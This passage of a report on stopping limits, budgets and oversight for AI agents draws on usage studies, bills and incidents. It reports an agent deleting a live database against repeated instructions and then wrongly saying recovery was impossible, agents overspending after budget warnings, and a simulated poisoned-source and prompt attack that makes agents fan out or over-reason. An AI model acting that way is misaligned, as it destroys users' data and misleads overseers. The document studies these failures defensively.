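A looser test for repetition catches more of it but costs more to run. McFadyen and colleagues' circuit breaker, for example, needed a second model to recognise repeated answers. It ended the runs it flagged, so the results don't show how many of them would have succeeded.

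For a developer with only API access, a repeated-call counter is the obvious place to start. A completeness check suits research and search agents, where the developer can list what the answer must contain. Asking the model whether it can still finish also works through an API, but given the error rates in BAGEN, a "no" should pause the run for a person or save it for later review. Activation-based detectors gave the strongest early signal in these tests, but they suit companies that run open models themselves and have enough labelled runs to calibrate the detectors.

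### Warnings before the hard limit

A warning lets the agent hand over what it has before the software stops it. Most agents have partial work worth keeping by then, such as a list of the files they've checked or the items still to process. Warnings can also reduce token use, as they did for the video agent described earlier.

The wording of a budget warning probably matters. GPT-5.4 hardly changed its behaviour when Wu and colleagues gave it a larger number of units in EcoAgent-Bench, so a figure such as "20% remaining" may have little effect on its own. An instruction to save the work, start no new subagents and report what is unfinished requires less planning. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of warning directly, though the test would be easy to run.

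The warning also has to come early enough for the agent to act on it. The models in BAGEN tended to underestimate how much more budget they would need, so an agent may start another attempt that it can't finish within the limit. A token budget makes this worse because later turns use more tokens. In the earlier example, a 50-turn run passes 80% of its total tokens at about turn 45. A warning at 80% would leave only about five turns to run the tests, fix any failures and write a summary, while a warning at 60% would leave about eleven.

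The agent can still ignore the warning. In the batch experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol overspent soon after noting that it should watch its budget. A developer can guard against this in software, for example by blocking new subagents and expensive tools once the agent passes the threshold.

### Why a hard limit is still needed

All three purpose-built stopping systems keep some fixed limit. Shrivastava's proof that the loop always ends relies entirely on its maximum number of rounds, because the drafts might never stop changing. AgentLoop limits iterations and time. Ruan and colleagues check only the first six turns, so a run that passes those checks continues until it finishes or reaches the environment's limit of 10 or 20 turns.

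A hard limit also stops the agent when a detector fails. If the model call that checks for completeness times out, or the log of repeated calls fills up and stops recording, the agent may keep working unchecked. A turn counter outside the model is much simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

An operator who uses a detector may be able to raise the hard limit, since fewer hopeless runs will reach it and slow runs that would succeed get more room to finish. This argument applies only to the cost of long runs, because the detectors look for failure, repetition or missing information. An agent about to delete the wrong customer's records may show none of these signs.

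## Records of interactive use: how long people let agents work

The experiments described so far used tasks that researchers had chosen, and nobody was waiting for the results. Anyone setting limits for an interactive product also needs to know how long agents work on users' own tasks and when users step in. Coding agents log every message and tool call, and several groups have used these logs to measure both.

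### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two sets of records. The first came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions and time each stretch of work. The second was a sample of nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through its API. Anthropic couldn't link these calls into runs, so they show what the agents did but not how long they worked.

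The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, changed much more, rising from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

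Working times didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the only cause of the rise. Regular users may also have come to trust the agent and given it more ambitious jobs. Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more independence than people give them. It contrasts the 99.9th percentile of working time, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 completes half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But it cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since an agent may need far less time than a person for the same job. Some of the recorded stretches of work should probably have ended sooner.

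Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so they used Claude to classify why people interrupted, how complex each task was and whether a person took part. In the cases the researchers could check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The study's estimate that 73% of API tool calls had a human in the loop is therefore an upper limit. The study also covers only one company's models, and its Claude Code data come almost entirely from programming, where people can test the results.

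### Later measurements

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in their daily work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs alongside their open-source code. Jellyfish Research used records from companies whose programmers work with Claude Code.

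| Source | Records from | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autumn 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | – | – | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 8 minutes (95th) | 27 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes | – |
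| Baumann and colleagues, Claude Code only | January to September 2026 | 20 seconds | Under 1.5 minutes | – | 55 minutes |

All four sources show mostly short stretches and a few very long ones. Jellyfish records time in whole minutes, with a minimum of one, so its median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds. The sources differ more on moderately long stretches. The 90th percentile for requests in Zhu and colleagues' data was 6.4 minutes, more than four times the figure in SWE-chat. A developer who relied on another product's 90th percentile could therefore be wrong by a factor of four.

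The later records don't show a continuing rise. Baumann and colleagues found that the median stayed stable from January to September while the tail fluctuated. In Jellyfish's data, the longest stretches with the model Opus 4.7 passed 150 minutes soon after its release and then settled near 90 minutes.

Elapsed time also overstates how much work an agent did. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another that woke every ten minutes to check something and produced no output. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the 4% of tool calls that took more than a minute accounted for 85% of the time spent on tools. A time limit could stop an agent during a slow build, even though it has used few turns and little money.

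The median request in those data took about two turns, the 90th percentile about 21 and the 99th about 87. A limit of 25 turns, like the default in VS Code, would have stopped between 1% and 10% of requests. At list prices, the median request cost $0.33 and the 99th percentile was $9.33.

### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

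Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something looks wrong.

The same figures could mean that experienced users are exposed to more problems. Someone who approves every action can reject a bad command at the prompt. With approvals off, the same command runs, and the user must interrupt the agent or accept the result. Longer stretches also leave more time for things to go wrong. If the chance of an interruption were the same in every minute, stretches nearly twice as long would raise the rate from 5% to about 9%, even if nobody watched more closely. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks might also explain part of the increase.

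Experience may not explain all of the difference. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Outside evidence is mixed. Earlier research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that people monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else, which is a reason to doubt that experienced users are always watching. But Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions stayed near 4.5% of stretches through 2026, while sessions in which the agent wrote almost all the code grew from under 20% to over 50%. If handing over more work always led to more interruptions, the rate should have risen. However, those figures come from a changing group of users, not the same individuals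 over time.

An interruption rate also reflects only the problems that users noticed. To find out how many problems they missed, a researcher would have to plant mistakes in the agent's work and see how often users stopped it.

Claude's classifications suggest that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. If that share was the same for new and experienced users, interruptions of this kind occurred in between 0.9% and 1.5% of all stretches.

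The 17% covers several problems that need different limits. A time-out on the tool would help with a hanging command, and a turn limit would help with an agent that does too much. A slow agent may only need more time, in which case the user's interruption was a false stop.

### Why one limit fits these records badly

A product that stopped every stretch after five minutes, almost seven times Anthropic's median, would have cut off more than a tenth of requests in the records from Zhu and colleagues and more than a twentieth in Jellyfish Research's. These included much of the substantial work. In Jellyfish's data, the longest 0.1% of stretches averaged 0.40 commits (saved sets of code changes), compared with 0.02 for the shortest 90%. The long stretches weren't necessarily more productive per minute, but people had evidently used them for larger jobs.

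A limit of 45 minutes would leave nearly all of that work uninterrupted, but a request that should take 45 seconds could run for 60 times as long. At the average pace and price in Zhu and colleagues' data, 45 minutes is about 95 turns and costs around $10. Most companies could afford that once, but the person who asked a simple question would be angrier about the wait, or about what the agent had changed during it, than about the cost.

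Long stretches are a small share of the total, but a regular user would still have them fairly often. Someone who starts 50 stretches a day would have one longer than the 99th percentile about every two days, so a hard limit at that point would regularly cut off their largest jobs.

The product can't easily choose the right limit from the request either, since the models in BAGEN predicted their remaining costs poorly. The user can often judge better once the agent has worked for a while, if they can see what it has done.

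### A default for interactive use

The first part of a good default is therefore visible progress. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about recorded agent sessions, such as where an error had occurred. They averaged 44.0 seconds per question with a display that laid out the agent's steps and 99.7 seconds with the ordinary log, and they answered more accurately with the display. The researchers were testing their own display, on finished sessions and with few participants. People watching a live agent while doing something else might gain less, but they would probably find the ordinary log no easier to read.

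Users also need a stop control that works immediately and keeps the finished work. In one SWE-chat session, a developer asked the agent to update a project's README file, its introductory page, but the agent started running installation commands. The developer interrupted and repeated the request word for word. No sensible time limit would have caught this mistake, because the agent made it almost immediately.

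For longer stretches, the software can add check-ins. It shouldn't rely on the agent to pause by itself, because an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing has no reason to ask. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with questions in only about 3% of stretches, though the two studies may have counted questions differently.

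Check-ins should become less frequent as a stretch goes on. By Jellyfish's figures, a first check-in at 8 minutes would interrupt 5% of stretches, a second at 27 minutes 1%, and a third at 94 minutes 0.1%. Someone who starts 50 stretches would see about three check-ins a day. A fixed check-in every 8 minutes would interrupt a 94-minute job 11 times.

Each pause to ask the user costs money, even if the user always says yes. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, Claude reread about 126,000 tokens of stored history in a typical turn. At the prices they list for Anthropic's Opus models, that costs about $0.06 while the history is in the cache. If the user takes more than five minutes to answer and the cache expires, storing the history again costs about $0.79. So one slow answer can cost more than twice as much as the whole median request.

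Half of the gaps before a user's next message lasted more than 1.4 minutes, a tenth lasted more than 20.6 minutes and a hundredth lasted more than 13.9 hours. An interactive product therefore has to allow for users who leave for lunch or for the day. The agent should save its state before it asks the user a question, so that the user can continue the next morning without repeating the work.

Users should be able to turn off check-ins for a single request. Otherwise, someone who starts an hour-long job and leaves could return to find that the agent paused after eight minutes, and saving its state doesn't prevent that delay. With check-ins off, a hard limit is the only limit on the request's length, so it has to be high enough for most successful long jobs to finish. The hard limit should also apply to users who stay, however many times they click "continue".

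Claude Code already applies one limit differently when no user is present. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the software asks the user what to do if an automated safety check blocks three of the agent's actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running without an interface, the software ends the run because there is nobody to ask.

### Whether people would read a check-in

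One objection is that people will learn to click "continue" without reading. They already do something similar with permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a specific action. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review when under pressure.

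Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

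The testers worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. Unless the dangerous prompt came at a random point, testers with long sessions may also have differed from the others. The fall from 17% to 5% is still hard to dismiss, and it agrees with older research on repeated warnings.

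Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they can't show how often approvals prevent it.

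This evidence is a good argument against asking at every step, but a weaker one against three check-ins a day. Making check-ins rare isn't enough, though, since most testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. The content of the question also seems to matter. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. In SWE-chat, the tool call that presents a finished plan made up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. Some of these may be rejected plans that the logs record as interruptions.

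People may reject more plans because plans are more often wrong, because changing one is easy before any work has started, or because a plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that most prompts in products show a raw command on one line, which gives the user less information than a plan or a view of the changed files.

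A check-in should therefore look more like a short progress report than a permission prompt. For the login repair, it might report that the agent has worked for 14 minutes, spent $3.40, and changed the two login files and the payment settings, and that three tests still fail. The user can then see that the agent changed the payment settings without being asked. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described similar problems, where the agent stayed within its permissions but did more than they wanted.

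A careless click also does less damage at a check-in than at a prompt to approve a dangerous command. If somebody continues a useless run at 8 minutes without reading the check-in, and the next one is at 27 minutes, the mistake costs about $4 at the average price in Zhu and colleagues' data. Approving a dangerous command can destroy a database, so check-ins can't replace separate controls on such commands.

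### What each product has to measure

The evidence strongly supports a stop control, which people already use in about one stretch in 20, and asking the user less often than at every action. The case for visible progress rests mainly on one small experiment. The evidence for check-ins based on length is indirect, because none of these studies tested them. It also doesn't establish what intervals to set, since the figures of 8, 27 and 94 minutes come from one company's customers in one spring, and a research assistant or a travel-booking agent would have quite different ones.

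A developer can start with the product's records of how long successful stretches last, keeping interrupted ones separate. It could then randomly assign users a first check-in at, say, 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and compare how many jobs each group completes, how much it spends and how many of its users turn check-ins off.

The share of people who click "continue" is a poor measure of whether check-ins work, since most runs may be worth continuing. The time they take to click is more informative. Participants in *From Watching to Steering* needed 44 seconds to answer a question about an agent's work even with the better display, so someone who clicks within a second has probably not read the report. The developer could also run Anthropic's test in a safe environment, with a check-in that describes an obviously unwanted change, and count how many people notice it.

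The developer should set the hard limit using separate data, from requests whose users turned check-ins off, and repeat the measurement when the model, the approval settings or the customers change. A limit set at Claude Code's 99.9th percentile in October 2025 would have been about 25 minutes. Three months later, the longest stretches lasted nearly twice that.

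## Surveys, code studies and bills from unattended work

An unattended agent stops only when it finishes, fails or reaches a limit, because nobody is there to interrupt it. Companies seldom publish logs of such work, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of developers, the code of their agents, and a few bills large enough to draw complaints.

### What developers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 about agents that had real users. They also surveyed 306 developers, 86 of whom described a system in production or a pilot.

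Sixty of the 86 answered a question about how many steps or cycles their agent could take before needing user input. Forty-one (68%) answered ten or fewer, and 28 of those answered four or fewer. Ten answered "tens", and four had no limit.

These answers don't support a default of ten turns. Pan and colleagues count model calls and tool calls as separate steps, so the login repair, with four turns and five tool calls, took nine steps. But because the question mentioned "steps or cycles", some developers may have counted whole passes through the loop. If each turn includes one tool call, ten steps could mean anything from five to ten turns. Some answers may also cover only part of a job, since three of the interviewed teams described agents that made tens of model calls in a single subtask.

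Many of these agents also had narrower jobs than a coding assistant. In 80% of the interviewed cases, the developers had fixed the main sequence of work in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. An agent like this may need only a few steps because its job is short, so its step count is of little use for estimating how long another agent needs to repair a large program. Teams that set hard limits on steps or model calls typically chose them by rules of thumb, so these limits, like the toolkits' defaults, may not be what works best.

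The sample is also limited, because Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events and an online course at the University of California, Berkeley, a developer meetup, and their own professional networks. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and some companies' policies kept their teams from taking part. For these reasons, Pan and colleagues don't present the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Even if the 60 developers were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%.

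The data are also a year old, and the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Agents in the full survey, which included prototypes and research systems, could take more steps than those in the deployed systems alone. If some of those prototypes have since gone into production, the share of deployed systems with ten steps or fewer has probably fallen.

In 15 of the 20 cases from the interviews, the agent could work asynchronously, meaning that nobody needed an immediate reply. Seven of these involved human review without time pressure, five ran in the background, and three mixed the two. Some teams collected requests and processed them hourly or overnight. So people attend some asynchronous work, but in many cases they see only the result.

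Some interviewed teams considered model fees negligible compared with the wages of the medical staff and engineers their agents help, which is plausible as long as the agents' runs end.

### Loops without an effective limit

Hou and colleagues built a scanner to find defects like the endless loop in bisheng, and ran it on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. It works in four stages:

1. The scanner translates each program into a common description of its model calls, tool calls, loops, growing histories and limits. This requires knowledge of each framework, because in LangGraph, for example, a loop can consist of connections between nodes, with no loop statement in the code.
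2. It draws a graph of which actions can lead to which others and looks for cycles that repeat a costly action or keep adding to the history.
3. For each cycle, it checks whether some limit covers the whole repeated path. An exit that depends on the model's reply doesn't count, because the model may never give that reply.
4. A language model removes likely false alarms.

The first three stages produced 340 candidates, which the language model reduced to 74. Hou and colleagues reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68 defects in 47 projects. In the other six cases, a limit existed but the scanner missed it, for example because it was a framework's default.

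The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, which is probably an underestimate. Hou and colleagues found seven further defects by checking alerts from two other methods, and all three methods may have missed others. The scanner covers eight frameworks and detects only loops that are visible in the code's structure, so it can't detect an agent that searches all night for the same missing document in slightly different words. Its final stage is also inconsistent. In three runs on the same candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed defects. A company could use such a scanner before release, but it would still need a run-time limit even if the scan found no defects.

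However, these are 68 places where an agent could loop forever, and Hou and colleagues didn't measure how often the loops start in practice.

Retries were the largest group, with 17 of the 68 defects. One project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can read the reply, ignoring each error and setting no maximum number of attempts. An occasional badly formatted reply would cause no trouble, but if the model consistently used the wrong format, the program would repeat the request forever.

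A sample assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar defect. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. Each failure makes the history longer, so the next attempt costs more.

A turn limit may not prevent this if it applies only to each run of the agent inside a larger loop. Suppose an agent has a limit of 25 turns, and a second model checks its answer and restarts the agent after every rejection. If the second model rejects 100 answers, the agent can take 2,500 turns without exceeding its limit.

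A defect in fewer than one project in a hundred can still be expensive, because a single endless run can cost more than hundreds of normal ones. At the average pace and price in Zhu and colleagues' coding records, an agent costs about $13 an hour, so one stuck overnight for 12 hours would cost about $160. If a batch of 1,000 items normally costs $200, that one item would nearly double the bill.

The same fault can also affect many items at once. If the batch runs ten items at a time and the program can't read any of the model's replies, all ten get stuck. By morning they have cost about $1,600, and the other 990 items haven't started.

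### Two bills and the automatic top-up

In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of Semafor, describes coming home from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an ambitious project on a computer he used remotely. The agent kept reviewing the same data, and he wasn't checking it because his connection abroad was poor. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI didn't refund it.

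Albergotti had never set a limit on how often Codex could buy more credit. Without automatic top-ups, a prepaid balance is a hard limit, because the agent has to stop when the money runs out. Automatic top-ups remove that limit. This bill was made up of nearly 100 charges of $5 each, and a cap of ten top-ups a month would have stopped the spending at around $50.

Codex's explanation was that it had taken the project's instructions "too literally". An agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, but whatever the cause, the payment settings had no cap that would have ended the loop.

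The second case comes from *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, for which Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio. Jenkins was at dinner when he saw that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. His account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever it ran out, a much larger top-up than in the first case. Many of his employees have spending limits and must ask for approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

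Jenkins was sending instructions from his phone, so this wasn't simply an agent looping on its own. He attributes much of the waste to his choice of models and to conversations that drifted, in which he kept asking for more of something before realising he wanted none of it. A limit on each run might not have helped, because every message could start a new run with a new allowance. A limit on total spending for the weekend would have worked, as would a check-in after the first $100.

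Top-ups of $5 produce many small charges that are easy to overlook, while with $1,000 top-ups even the first extra charge is large. Either way, the account needs a separate daily or monthly cap on the total that stops the work when it is reached, instead of only sending an email.

Two bills can't show how often this happens, because people who lost $3 to a looping agent or whose limits worked don't usually write about it.

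### How much a survey of runaway sessions can show

Cognizant (2026), a technology consultancy that sells a product for controlling AI costs, surveyed 250 senior managers responsible for technology spending at large companies in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It reported that 97% of the organisations had seen an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and that 36% had seen such sessions materially affect their budget or operations.

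The 97% figure is less alarming than it looks, even setting aside the commercial interest. One unexpectedly expensive session is enough for a company to be counted, and a large company may have run many thousands of sessions. If each session had a 0.35% chance of costing more than expected, 97% of companies would have had at least one such session after 1,000 sessions. An expensive session may also have been worth the money. The 36% figure is more relevant, but managers decided for themselves what counted as a material effect.

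Only 32% of the organisations had an automatic breaker for loops and retries, making it the least common safeguard in the survey. This is consistent with the code study's finding that unbounded retries were the most common defect. But Cognizant doesn't report whether organisations with breakers had fewer costly sessions, so the survey can't show that they work. Cognizant also found that 72% of the organisations had exceeded their AI budgets, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove runaway agents were the cause.

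### Fan-out from a poisoned source

An attacker can also deliberately send an agent into a runaway loop. SC Media describes a simulation by the security company Forcepoint in which a research agent looks up a topic and gets back a long list of related topics. The agent is instructed to investigate related items, so it looks those up too, and each result lists more.

Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With a call budget, a limit on how many levels deep it could follow the topics, and a circuit breaker for sudden growth, it made one call at a cost of $0.02.

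The 500-to-one difference results from the set-up. Forcepoint chose the price and stopped the "unlimited" agent at 500 calls, so a different ceiling would have given a different ratio. The data source was simulated, and Forcepoint has not seen this attack in real use. Forcepoint also recommends the kinds of control that the demonstration supports.

The number of calls also doesn't show whether the protected agent could still do useful research. Stopping after one call would be a false stop for most legitimate questions. A better test would give both agents a mixture of ordinary and poisoned sources, then count correct answers as well as calls. It would also switch on the three controls separately, since the demonstration can't show which of them was necessary.

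These limits cover different cases. As with VS Code's nested subagents, a depth limit doesn't restrict width, so a first page that lists 200 related topics can still lead to 200 more calls. A call budget stops that, and a breaker can stop it earlier if it detects the sudden growth.

Forcepoint based its scenario on a list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The entry on "unbounded consumption" covers applications that don't adequately control how many resources they use. It rose from tenth in the 2025 list to sixth in 2026.

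OWASP gives an example where a turn costs about $0.001 at the start of a session and $0.50 by turn 100. If the cost rises in a straight line, the session costs about $25. No single request is expensive enough to trigger a per-request limit, but ten such sessions cost $250. The increase is much steeper than in the earlier token example, where turn 100 reads about 41 times as many tokens as turn 1. An increase this steep would fit an agent that starts with a very short prompt and collects long results.

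An attack can also take place within one response. Forcepoint describes adding a sentence to an ordinary question to tell the model to examine its own reasoning from every possible angle. The model then writes far more reasoning than the question needs, without taking another turn or calling a tool. Only a limit on the response's length, cost or time would stop this early.

### How retries multiply a limit

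Retries can raise the maximum cost of a batch even when the limit on each run stays the same. Suppose an operator has 1,000 items to process and limits each run to $0.50. If each item runs once, the batch can cost at most $500. If the software tries each failed item up to three times and starts a new counter for each attempt, an item can cost $1.50 and the batch $1,500. If a scheduler can also run the whole batch three times, the maximum rises to $4,500.

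The operator may not notice this for months. If one attempt in ten fails at random, the 1,000 items need about 1,110 attempts, which cost at most $555. The bill approaches $1,500 only when nearly every attempt fails after using most of its allowance. That could happen if a web page changed and every agent kept searching for a button that no longer exists. The operator would then pay for 3,000 attempts and have almost no completed items.

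Retries should therefore draw on the item's original budget. If the budget is $0.50 and the first attempt spends $0.20 before the connection drops, the second has $0.30 left. With a gateway such as LiteLLM, this requires using the same session identifier for every attempt.

The drawback is that a late failure can leave too little money for another attempt. If an item has used $0.45 of its $0.50 limit when the connection drops, the remaining $0.05 probably won't cover a full rerun, though it may be enough to resume from a saved state. If the software can't resume, it should set the item aside for later instead of quietly giving it another $0.50.

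Retries suit temporary problems, such as a lost connection or an overloaded service. They make less sense after the agent has used up its budget, or when the same input has produced the same error twice. Before restarting all such items in a batch, the operator should restart a sample to see whether it helps.

### A default for batch work

None of these studies compared ways of limiting a batch, so the design below is based on the arithmetic and on how overspending happened in the cases above. The amounts are for the invented batch of 1,000 items, at an assumed average of $0.20 each.

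| Control | Setting in the example | When the batch reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per item, all attempts together | $0.50 | The item goes into a queue and the batch continues |
| Time per item | 20 minutes | The software stops the item and frees its place |
| Attempts per item | 3, for temporary errors only | The item goes into the queue |
| Items running at once | 10 | Further items wait |
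| Failures | 10 of the last 20 items | The batch pauses |
| Budget per batch | $300 | No further items start |
| Budget per day, all batches together | $400 | The gateway refuses further calls |

Eilon Cohen, an expert on the OWASP list quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, recommends a similar combination of budgets for each user and session, limits on steps and tool calls, time-outs, concurrency limits and circuit breakers. He says limiting the number of requests is no longer enough because one request can turn into hundreds of operations. The evidence for combining these controls is mostly that each covers a failure the others miss.

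#### The trial batch

The operator should first run about 50 randomly chosen items and have a person check the results. With a limit of $0.50 per item, the run costs at most $25. If a fault affects 5% of items, the trial has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. For a fault that affects 1%, the chance is only 39%, so the operator still needs the other limits to deal with rare faults.

Using the first 50 items in the file would be easier but less reliable, because they may all come from the same customer or year. The person should also check the answers, not just whether the agent finished. In Sonthalia and colleagues' batch experiment, the run that delivered only 49 answers had ended normally.

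#### The batch budget

The limit for one item has to be well above the average, because some items take much longer than others. Over 1,000 items, most of these differences cancel out. If the average cost per item is $0.20 with a standard deviation of $0.15, and the costs are independent, the total will be between about $191 and $209 in 95% of batches.

The operator doesn't know the true average, however. An estimate from 50 trial items puts the total between about $158 and $242. A batch budget of $300 leaves room for this uncertainty and some retries, but is well below the $500 that the per-item limits would allow. If a batch reaches $300, the likely cause is a problem affecting many items or a trial that didn't resemble the full list.

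The software also needs to prevent items that run at the same time from spending the same remaining money. It can reserve the full $0.50 from the batch budget before starting each item, then return whatever the item doesn't use. Without reservations, ten items could start when only $0.50 is left and spend a total of up to $5.

#### Stopping before the money runs out

A budget stops a faulty batch only after the batch has spent all of it. Pausing the batch when ten of the last 20 items have failed can stop it much sooner. If ten items run at once and a fault affects all of them, the batch would pause after spending less than $10.

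If a tenth of items normally fail, independently of each other, the chance that at least ten of 20 items will fail is about seven in a million, so false alarms should be rare. But failures may cluster if the list is sorted, for instance with all the scanned documents last, so the software should shuffle the items first. This rule counts failures after they happen, while the detectors described earlier try to predict them during a run.

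Items that never finish don't count as failures until something stops them, so the breaker can't catch them on its own. The 20-minute time limit ends those runs, and the breaker pauses the batch after ten of them. At about $13 an hour each, ten stuck agents would spend roughly $43 in that time. The $0.50 limit per item would usually stop them sooner, after about two minutes each, but a command that hangs without using tokens would run for the full 20.

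#### The daily budget

A budget for each run of a batch job doesn't limit total spending if the job restarts. If a scheduler restarted the job every hour for eight hours with a new $300 budget each time, the job could spend $2,400. A daily budget of $400 would stop it during the second run.

The operator should enforce the daily budget at the gateway or the provider, because a faulty batch program may fail to count its spending. Forcepoint similarly recommends a hard spending cap for each API key, the code that identifies an account to the provider. Automatic top-ups should be off, or at least stop at the same amount.

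A daily budget renews every morning even if nobody has checked the spending, a weakness that is obvious from the two private bills. At $400 a day, a fault that begins on Friday evening could cost $1,200 by the end of Sunday. Even a $20 daily limit would have allowed $280 of spending during a fortnight abroad. A batch that uses up its daily budget should stay paused until a person releases it, and a monthly cap should limit the total from days that end just below the daily limit.

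Someone also has to be responsible for releasing it. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who described the simulation, points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely examine how an agent works. In Cognizant's survey, fewer than half of the organisations had defined when a person steps in for most of their workflows. The alert should therefore go to a named person who can see the spending and stop the job. An alert at half the budget is useful during the day, but the limit also has to work at night, when nobody may see the alert.

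#### Saved progress and unfinished items

The software should save each result as soon as the item is complete. If the batch stops after 900 items with nothing saved, repeating them costs about $180. Running each item separately also keeps one stop from losing the whole batch, as happened in Sonthalia and colleagues' experiment.

Saving results doesn't stop a retry from repeating an action on another system, such as sending a letter. Six of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed avoided this by letting their agents only read data. For actions that the agent can't safely repeat, the software should hold an interrupted item in the queue until someone has checked what happened.

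The queue should store each item with the reason it stopped, its cost and, where possible, its saved session. This keeps a few difficult items from delaying the rest and lets the operator measure false stops.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 items go to the queue after reaching the $0.50 limit. The operator can choose ten at random and continue them with a total limit of $2 each, which costs at most another $15. If seven finish correctly, the old limit was probably too low for items like these, and the operator can decide whether the extra cost is worth it. If none finish, a higher limit is less promising, although a sample of ten is too small to rule out success for as many as a quarter of the others.

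## Incidents with powerful tools and the limits that would have mattered

An item that reaches its budget can wait in a queue until somebody looks at it. But an agent may need only one inexpensive call to delete a database, and a review after that would come too late to prevent the deletion.

Public accounts of such losses often give too little detail to learn from. When the finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared from a server in 2026, a newspaper's sources blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. In each of the four cases below, the person who lost the data described what happened. These cases can't show how often agents cause such losses, but three include enough detail to reconstruct which tools the agent had and which limits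 applied.

### Four cases of lost data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. According to his company, SaaStr, he had worked on it for more than 100 hours when the agent deleted a database with 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company profiles. The agent could edit code and run commands on the database. Lemkin hadn't realised that the test and live versions of the application shared that database.

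After some queries returned empty results, the agent ran a single command that updates a database's structure, which dropped every table, according to *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026), a post for a company that sells database tools. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, and a file of standing instructions contained the same rule, but nothing outside the model enforced it.

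The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that he tried a rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake should therefore check the options with the provider, not the agent.

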